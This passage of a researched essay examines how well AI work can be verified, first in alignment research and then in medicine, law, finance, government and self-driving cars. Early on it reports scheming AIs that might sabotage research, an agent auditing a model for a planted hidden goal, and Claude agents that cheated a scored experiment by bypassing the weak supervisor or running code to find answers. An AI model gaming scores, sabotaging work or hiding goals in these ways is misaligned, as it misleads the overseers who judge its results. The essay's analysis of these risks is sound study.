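To get around this problem, Carlsmith prefers to automate the testable part of alignment research first and use it to improve how the rest is judged. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce those results. Automated researchers could run a very large number of these experiments, because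 most need only computers and many use less computing power than capabilities research.

The plan becomes much harder if the AIs doing the research are scheming, which means deliberately working against the people in charge of them. A schemer could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. It might also do excellent work in biology and poor work in alignment, so its success in biology would no longer be good evidence about its alignment work. Carlsmith thinks safe automation has "a real shot" but could fail in several ways, including by running out of time.

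### AI systems as alignment researchers

Anthropic tested part of this approach in 2025 by building AI agents to audit other models. In one exercise, researchers gave an agent a model with a hidden goal they had planted, so they could check whether its answer was right. The agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a second agent combined the findings of many investigations. In a real audit, nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so an agent with these success rates would be useful for suggesting what to investigate but couldn't show that a model has no hidden goal.

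A larger experiment followed in 2026. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The strong model learns from the weak model's often mistaken answers. Researchers then measure the share of the performance gap it recovers:

(A − A_weak)/(A_strong − A_weak)

Here A is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, A_weak is the weak model's accuracy, and A_strong is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct answers. In a hypothetical case where A_weak is 60% and A_strong is 80%, a method that brings A to 70% recovers half the gap.

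The Next Web reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in a week. The Claude agents recovered 97% after about 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents shared findings with each other and submitted their methods to a server that returned a score.

The agents' best method carried over unevenly to other work, recovering 94% of the gap on new mathematics problems but only 47% on coding. When Anthropic tried the method in training one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. On mathematics problems, one ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose the most common answer, which was usually right. On coding problems, another ran the code to find out which answers were correct. Anthropic noticed and disqualified these entries.

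This experiment is the best evidence so far that AI can beat people at a piece of alignment research. But Anthropic chose a problem with a numerical score, and its researchers still had to read the methods to catch the cheating. An agent rewarded with the same kind of score for writing a safety argument would have many more ways to mislead its judges.

Anthropic has also tested research judgement by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The test probably favours Claude, since people are most likely to choose badly at difficult moments. It also requires someone to be able to tell which step was better, which is still an unsolved problem for conceptual research.

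### AI research first, or everything else?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI research to be automated first. It considers AI a superhuman researcher once a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if those humans were the best in the world. Every forecaster in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expects this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

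The forecasters' main evidence is METR's investigation. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, AI alone has multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches the forecasters' figure. Under their most aggressive model, from August, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4%. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

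| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending workers' own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

The first three methods all depend on what is happening at Anthropic, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. The forecasts also change quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had reported only slightly earlier dates than before. Their AI 2027 scenario has also been too fast on some measures. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. By November, though, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated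 that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that AI would automate ordinary work before research. They pointed out that research is a small part of the economy, so automating ordinary work is worth far more. Researchers also need many different skills, and by the time AI has them all, it should be able to do most other jobs. And AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas, so even an unlimited supply of researchers would speed it up only so much.

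The evidence up to late 2026 favours the AI Futures Project's view that AI enters AI research first. AI leads a quarter of one company's AI research, while most workers in the wider economy still use it for only some of their tasks. But Erdil and Barnett's argument is mainly about complete automation, and Anthropic had not reached level 5 in any of the work it measured. If the last human tasks in AI research turn out to be bottlenecks, automation of the wider economy could still overtake automation of AI research.

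If AI research is automated first, AI could become able to automate work in many other fields within a few years, as in the medical example. Checks that rely on reasoning or computer experiments might keep up, but those that require years of patient records, crashes or loan defaults would not, unless firms waited for the results. The pressure Carlsmith hopes for would also come late, because drug companies and banks would have had little experience of judging AI's work before the most capable systems reached them.

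In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) observes that many people who expect very capable AI soon also expect it to transform the real world slowly. If they are right, there would be more time to collect field evidence in physical work such as transport or manufacturing than in work done entirely on computers.

If broad automation comes first, each field has more time to record failures while AI systems are still relatively weak. Firms would also develop better checks before anyone handed AI research over to AI completely. The drawback is that more fields would now start using AI before their checks were ready. In the medical example, a hospital that adopted AI in 2031, while research continued at its present pace, would use it for three years before the checks were ready in 2034.

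One possible advantage of automating AI research first is that automated researchers might solve the fourth level of verification sooner. If people could confirm that they had, every field that uses the same models would benefit.

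## How far have checks come in medicine, law, finance and government decisions?

Medicine, law, finance and government all rely on checks that consist of waiting for real outcomes, and faster AI research can't shorten that wait. The time a check takes varies so much between tasks in the same field that a single rating for each field would be misleading. In law, for example, checking a citation takes minutes, but people may never learn whether settling a case was the right decision.

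| Work | When errors show | Level needed | Level reached by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading screening scans | About two years | Rare-failure bound | Reliability measurement, for the few products with large trials |
| Medical advice from chatbots | Days to years, if anyone follows up | Rare-failure bound | Reliability measurement, mostly on test conversations |
| Legal citations | Minutes, if someone looks | Output check | Output check |
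| Legal strategy | Years, often never | Reliability measurement | None |
| Card fraud detection | Days to months | Reliability measurement | Reliability measurement |
| Lending and insurance | Years | Rare-failure bound | Partial reliability measurement |
| Benefit and tax decisions | Weeks to years | Rare-failure bound | Reliability measurement where officials audit random samples |

These are the needs when a person can still step in. An agent that could treat patients, move money or stop benefits on its own authority would also need alignment evidence, which none of these fields has.

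### Approved medical devices

A diagnosis is correct if it matches the disease the patient turns out to have. If a scan looks suspicious, a biopsy can show within days whether the patient has cancer. If the scan looks clear, doctors don't take a biopsy, and a missed cancer is found only when it causes symptoms or appears on a later scan. Lenders similarly don't learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, but in medicine the missing outcomes usually become known eventually.

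Most of the AI that regulators have approved reads images. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. None used generative AI. Radiology has the most devices, and Mesko notes that most devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is similar to one already on sale. Makers usually do this by testing the device's accuracy on scans with known answers, without a trial to see whether patients do better.

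Very few AI medical devices have been tested in trials that measure patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for evidence on every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had links to a registered prospective trial, meaning one that follows patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results, and three had evidence on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Three is very few for a field where errors can kill, even though the search covered only one trial registry and one index of papers and will have missed some studies, and some devices, such as software that sharpens an image, may not need a trial of that kind.

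A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how much work better evidence takes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers 105,934 women. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the AI group, software decided whether each scan needed one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

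There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would pass if the top of the confidence interval was no higher than 1.20, or 20% worse, so it passed narrowly. The trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, looks more impressive, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. It equals S/(S + I), where S is the number of cancers found at screening and I is the number of interval cancers, those found in the following two years. With about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, these percentages imply that screening found about 338 and 262 cancers. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports a matching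 29% increase in detection, and a 44% cut in radiologists' reading work. But the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the women who had them.

This is still some of the best evidence for AI in any high-stakes job. But it supports a system in which a radiologist reads every scan, and is little evidence for a system without radiologists. The study also took nearly five years, from the first woman's enrolment in April 2021 to publication in January 2026. A maker that updates its software every year would have replaced the tested version several times by then.

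### Chatbots in the clinic

General chatbots reached patients without a trial like the Swedish one. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. Under US law, whether software counts as a medical device depends on the use its maker intends, so a general chatbot can answer medical questions without FDA clearance. Doctors are more cautious, at least about the central parts of their job. Only about 5% of workers who prescribe treatments use generative AI for that task.

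Most of the evidence on chatbots comes from benchmarks. OpenAI reports that its models' scores on HealthBench doubled between GPT-4o and o3. Because answers earn partial credit, a score of 60% doesn't mean 60% of the answers are safe. HealthBench is useful for comparing models' responses to a clear conversation, but it can't measure whether patients mention the right symptoms or follow the advice.

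The same limit applies to Microsoft's diagnostic system, which was more accurate than generalist doctors under simulated conditions, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people invented medical scenarios and had some of them consult a chatbot. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in under 35%, no better than people who used their usual sources. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a benchmark without users wouldn't show whether they do.

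The best evidence on real patients comes from a randomised trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). It took place at 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health, where clinical officers with three years' training see patients on their own. A tool built on GPT-4o reads their notes during the visit and warns them of possible mistakes. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a baby who seemed to have a cold. The tool suggested checking his heart, and he was found to have a heart defect.

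The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients in under three months. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may help a little or not at all.

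Expert reviewers were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had used the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) had already found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors in about 40,000 visits at the same company's clinics. A hospital that judged the tool only by reviewing notes would conclude that it worked well, even though it had no clear effect on patients' recovery.

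Part of the explanation may be that staff often ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated about 92% as safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. The clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases, and the experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 72%. The officers seem to have filtered out far more good advice than bad, which is the opposite of the automation bias that people often worry about.

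The trial was much too small to rule out rare harms. Independent reviewers attributed no serious event to the tool, which by the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of about one in 1,600 on such events, if the reviewers would have recognised one. Comparing rare outcomes between groups takes even more patients. The usual approximation is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

where n is the number of patients needed in each group, p is the normal rate of the outcome and δ is the difference the trial should be able to detect. About 0.35% of patients in the trial died or went to hospital. To detect a reduction of a quarter, each group would need about 73,000 patients, or 146,000 in all. Agweyu and colleagues likewise report that a trial of modest effects on rare events would need more than 100,000.

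### Approval first or evidence first?

The FDA is now considering whether to accept some of the evidence after a device goes on sale. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. FDA (2026) said these devices may bring risks that older AI devices don't. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the discussion paper's main ideas. Risk would depend on how independently the device acts and how badly an error could hurt someone. Before approval, the maker would test the device much as medical schools test students, first on benchmarks and then in clinical settings. For example, the device could run alongside doctors without affecting their decisions. After approval, the maker might repeat the benchmarks and have doctors review a sample of outputs.

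The agency might accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterward. The statistical case for this is good. If a device seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 patients has only about a 10% chance of including even one case, while 300,000 users would include about 30. Only widespread use can show that serious harm is that rare or rarer, so a regulator that required this evidence before approval would never approve anything. The drawback is that those 30 patients are harmed while the evidence accumulates, and a monitoring system that relies on doctors' reports may miss most of these cases.

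Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance and changes no policy. But the FDA has begun a smaller experiment, a pilot called TEMPO, in which makers of digital devices for chronic disease can ask it not to enforce the requirement for authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. The pilot therefore has a positive verification lag by design. The agency chose the first manufacturer in July 2026 (FDA, 2026).

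*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the discussion paper drew hundreds of comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because the groups believe developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. That is a significant admission, because the usual assurance about medical AI is that a doctor will check it. Tools for patients may need tighter controls, because people without medical training are less likely than doctors to recognise an error (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

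### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have adopted AI faster than doctors. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that half of the workers who do legal research use generative AI for it, and that 96% of law firms' summer associates said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. People who can't afford a lawyer also use AI.

The best-known failure is the invented citation. In 2023, a New York judge penalised two lawyers for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Since then, courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, Hicks reports. The count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin of HEC Paris, who is profiled in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. In Britain, the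 barrister Matthew Lee had found 76 confirmed or suspected cases by 3 September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, Lee, 2026) and 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee, 2026).

These counts don't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. The counts could rise because AI is getting worse, because more people use it, or because judges have learned to look for false citations. Lawyers have reason to be careful. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a lawyer whom a federal judge removed from a case and ordered to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

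Controlled tests have measured error rates for legal AI tools. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support what they said, between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 without a legal database did so 43% of the time. In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI tested AI products and lawyers on short legal research questions. The AI products scored 74–78% overall and the lawyers 69%, so both still got many questions wrong.

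### Citations and strategies

Anyone can check whether a cited case exists by looking it up. Finding the quoted words in the judgment takes a few minutes more. Confirming that the case supports the lawyer's point takes longer, because someone has to read and understand the judgment.

In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants told the court that the opposing lawyer's brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a correction. But according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction only removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the cases in place. Software that searches for invented quotations would have passed the new version.

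The defendants noticed because they had a strong reason to read every line. Courts have used a form of debate for centuries, and it catches errors well when both sides have good lawyers. It works badly when one side has no lawyer, and it doesn't work at all for the advice a client gets in private.

Strategy is the hardest part of legal work to verify. Suppose a company sues for $200,000 and the other side offers $100,000 to settle. An AI tool estimates that the company has a 60% chance of winning and would spend another $30,000 on a trial. Going to trial is then worth 0.6 × $200,000 − $30,000 = $90,000 on average, so the tool recommends settling. If the company settles, nobody will learn whether it would have won. If it goes to trial and wins, the advice may still have been sound, because it was based on a 60% chance of winning.

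A law firm could test the estimates by collecting cases where the tool gave a 60% chance and counting the wins. It would need about 100 comparable trials to measure the win rate to within 10 percentage points, but most civil disputes settle before trial. The cases that reach trial also differ from the ones that settle. Hicks warns about AI arguments that quietly hurt the client, and such an error might never appear in any database.

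### How often models guess

A model invents a citation when it doesn't know a case and answers anyway. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has a test of factual questions, AA-Omniscience, that measures how often models answer without knowing. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share where it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

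| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Not stated | 4% |

The first figure is from Artificial Analysis's November 2026 report, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the others from its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. All four are leading models released within a few months of each other, but their rates differ almost fifteenfold.

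Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 out of 1,000 questions. If one guesses on 59% of the other 400, it gives 236 wrong answers, which are 28% of all the answers it gives. If the other guesses on only 4%, it gives 16 wrong answers, which are under 3% of its total. A law firm that chose between them on general ability alone could end up with the model whose answers are false about ten times as often.

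The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, so a model with a higher rate can still be wrong less often overall. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong on 5.9% of all questions, while one that knows 30% and guesses on 11% of the rest is wrong on 7.7%. Legal and medical tools can also look facts up, which should reduce guessing. A hospital or law firm would have to measure the error rate of the whole system on its own work, and repeat the measurement whenever the supplier changed the model.

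### Trading and fraud

Finance has both the fastest and some of the slowest feedback of the four fields. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance, 75% of firms used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% ran fully without people. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

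A trading system learns its profit or loss within seconds, but a profit may be luck. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. Telling skill from luck with reasonable confidence takes about

T ≈ (2/Sharpe ratio)²

years. A very fast trading strategy with a ratio of 6 needs about six weeks. A good long-term strategy with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years. Quick feedback on each trade therefore gives a quick reliability measurement only for strategies that make many nearly independent bets.

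It gives even less protection against rare disasters. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares uncontrollably for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The losses were visible almost from the start, but staff couldn't find the cause in time. The software wasn't AI, but a more capable trading agent could lose money just as fast.

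Card fraud is easier to check. Customers dispute charges they don't recognise, usually within weeks, so the bank learns which frauds its system missed. When the system blocks a payment, the bank can ask the customer whether it was genuine. Unlike a lender, the bank therefore learns about both kinds of error. Criminals change their methods, so last month's error rate may be out of date, but the bank can keep measuring the rate.

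The same bank may have no idea how well it detects money laundering. It reports suspicious customers to the authorities but seldom hears whether it was right, and launderers have no reason to tell it about the payments it missed.

### Lending and insurance

Lenders wait years to learn whether their decisions were sound, while insurers' waits vary by type of policy and claim. A car insurer knows within a year or two what most damage claims cost, but injury claims can take many years to settle, and a life insurance policy can run for decades. In surveys by the association of US state insurance regulators, 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers said they were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it. The higher share among car insurers, who get the quickest feedback, is consistent with slow feedback limiting adoption, but car insurers also handle far more claims,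 which may also explain the difference.

When an insurer refuses a claim, an appeal is often the only check. In a lawsuit that began in 2023, patients' families allege that the American insurer UnitedHealth used an AI tool to cut off care for elderly people. They say that over 90% of appealed refusals turned out to be wrong, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. If both figures are right, out of 100,000 refusals, 200 led to an appeal and about 180 of those succeeded. Nobody has measured the error rate among the other 99,800, and the 90% can't be assumed to apply to them, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

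A bigger danger for the financial system is that many firms may make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten lenders each have a 5% chance in any year of badly underestimating their losses. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five of them do so in the same year is about one in 16,000. If all ten use the same model, the chance is one in 20, and all ten would underestimate their losses together. Each lender's record would look the same in both cases, so no lender could discover the problem by testing its own model.

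This can also happen to firms with different suppliers if they train their models on the same data or reward them for the same goal. In August 2007, many investment funds that had separately built similar computer strategies lost heavily within a few days, because when one fund sold its holdings, the others' holdings lost value too.

Supervisors have described this risk clearly but have only begun to measure it. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge risks together, and that trading models could amplify a crisis by acting alike. It also warned that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. That would be an alignment failure, and measuring the model's error rate in calm markets couldn't reveal it. In October 2025, the Financial Stability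 Board, which coordinates supervisors internationally, found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data on firms' dependence on a few suppliers.

In January 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's supervisors for a "wait-and-see" approach and called for stress tests designed around AI. The FCA opened a review of AI in consumer finance the same month. A stress test would have to run many firms' models against each other in a simulated crisis, because testing them one at a time would miss the failure the supervisors fear.

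### Robodebt

For many government decisions, the law and the facts determine the right answer. An official can often check a single benefit payment against payslips, but the claimant may be the only person who notices an error, and may lack the money or confidence to dispute it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a well-documented example. The government compared the income people reported while on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. It spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any difference as a sign of overpayment. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits from January to June. The government would calculate their income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when they earned nothing, and so would demand money back.

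Officials had previously contacted employers to check such cases. The new scheme left people to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips that were years old. It demanded more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The software used simple arithmetic, not AI, and it worked as designed, so it would have passed any test of whether it computed averages correctly.

Robodebt took so long to stop mainly because officials were free to ignore correct rulings against it. Slow feedback had little to do with the delay. In 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, so the rulings applied only to the people who had brought those cases, and it continued the scheme for more than two years. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt had been neither fair nor legal.

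### AI in government now

Governments now use AI for much more than they did then. The US Government Accountability Office found that 11 federal agencies reported 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, while uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Many involve routine office work, but some affect the benefits people receive. Since January 2026, private companies in a six-state pilot have used AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, should approve certain treatments in advance. Only a human clinician may refuse approval. The companies earn a share of the money saved by avoiding unnecessary care, so they profit from refusals. A wrong refusal also looks like a saving if the patient never appeals.

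The White House budget office told federal agencies in April 2025 to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the AI, but their own AI officers can grant exemptions. The European Union's equivalent rules for high-risk AI won't apply until at least December 2027.

Audits have found large gaps in more basic information. In 2024, the Dutch national audit office counted 433 AI systems across 70 government organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and only 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms. These gaps existed even though the Dutch government had promised more openness after its benefits scandal and was trying harder than most.

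Britain's welfare department tested one of its systems, a model that selects which claims for benefit advances to check for fraud. An internal analysis, released in 2024, found significant differences by age, nationality and disability in how often the model wrongly singled people out. The department kept using it, arguing that a person makes every final decision. But that person sees only the claims the model selected and can't correct its choice of whom to investigate.

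Random samples, like those that US states already take of food benefit cases, would measure reliability better than appeals do. But if a minority group makes up 2% of claimants, a sample of 2,000 decisions would include only about 40 from that group. If the true error rate were 5%, the estimate for the group would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. To find out whether its system was failing the group, an agency would have to sample the group separately.

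## How far have checks come in vehicles, power plants and weapons?

A fatal crash or a missile strike can't be undone the way an agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped. Exposure rankings put most work with vehicles, power plants and weapons near the bottom, but they don't count AI that steers cars, opens valves or picks targets.

### How many miles are enough?

Self-driving cars are the most fully documented case. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

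Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the easiest of the three versions of the question that Kalra and Paddock asked, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test.

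| Goal, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no worse than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Measure a human-level rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million |

A bigger improvement takes far fewer miles to prove. If a car had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, about 580 million miles would give a good chance of proving it was safer. For injuries, about 8 million miles would be enough.

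Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before release. A company can collect the miles needed for proof by carrying passengers, but then the passengers and everyone else on the road take part in the test.

### What Waymo's record shows

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's easiest case. But that case requires no deaths, and Waymo cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by late 2025. Another vehicle ran into the Waymo in both crashes, though the human death rate also includes crashes that the victims didn't cause. Two deaths in 271 million miles are compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3 per 100 million, about twice the human rate in the RAND report. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to reach a statistically significant finding on deaths.

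The evidence on injuries is far stronger. Waymo had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Even allowing for luck with such a small number, the reduction is probably at least 85%. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, about 180 instead of 1,020.

These are Waymo's own figures, but other people can check them because the company publishes its mileage and identifies each crash in the federal records. Waymo researchers led the latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction they found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

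The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers. The main difficulty is that people leave many crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes passed that test. On this basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers from 2021 to 2024, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, although the two studies adjusted for unreported crashes in different ways.

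Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but this explains very little of the gap. In an insurance study of 25 million miles that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, considers the whole question open. That is right for deaths, but too pessimistic for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates.

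The result may not hold on other roads, because the comparison leaves out freeways and none of the cities in it gets much snow. The comparison also pools many versions of the software, so a new version could be worse than the old ones for months before the total showed it.

Crash totals can also hide a specific weakness. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway trips in 2026 after some drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Passing a stopped school bus endangers children but usually injures nobody, so the fault has little effect on the injury rate.

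Waymo's expansion still followed the evidence fairly closely. It opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 with almost no driverless record, so the launch came before the checks. But *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison that found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, and about 97% of the miles Waymo had driven by June 2026 came after that point.

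No other robotaxi company can show the same, because none of the others publishes its full mileage. IIHS found 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police involving cars from Cruise, a former rival, and 10 involving cars from Zoox, but nobody can calculate a crash rate for either company without its mileage.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal equipment standards, and no federal standard tests how well an automated system drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, began work on such a test in 2026. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

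Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that an outside test is feasible. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, they tested an open-source driving system in simulations and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of 14 required skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A test like this can keep a bad system off the road, but showing that a good one kills fewer people than human drivers do still takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

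NHTSA has moved faster to remove rules than to add them. It proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless cars, and by the end of July it had cleared some robotaxis to run without steering wheels, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Tesla didn't apply for an exemption for its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in September, the same week Tesla began carrying passengers in the car in Austin. Tesla expanded to Dallas in November and announced Miami for December while the investigation was unresolved.

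Most other large car markets follow United Nations vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026, the UN body responsible adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Its safety management must also pass an audit, and its simulations must meet credibility standards (UN News, 2026). In GlobalAutoRegs' record of the negotiations, a Japanese delegate explains that the drafts rely more on these documents and on monitoring in use than on tests with a pass mark.

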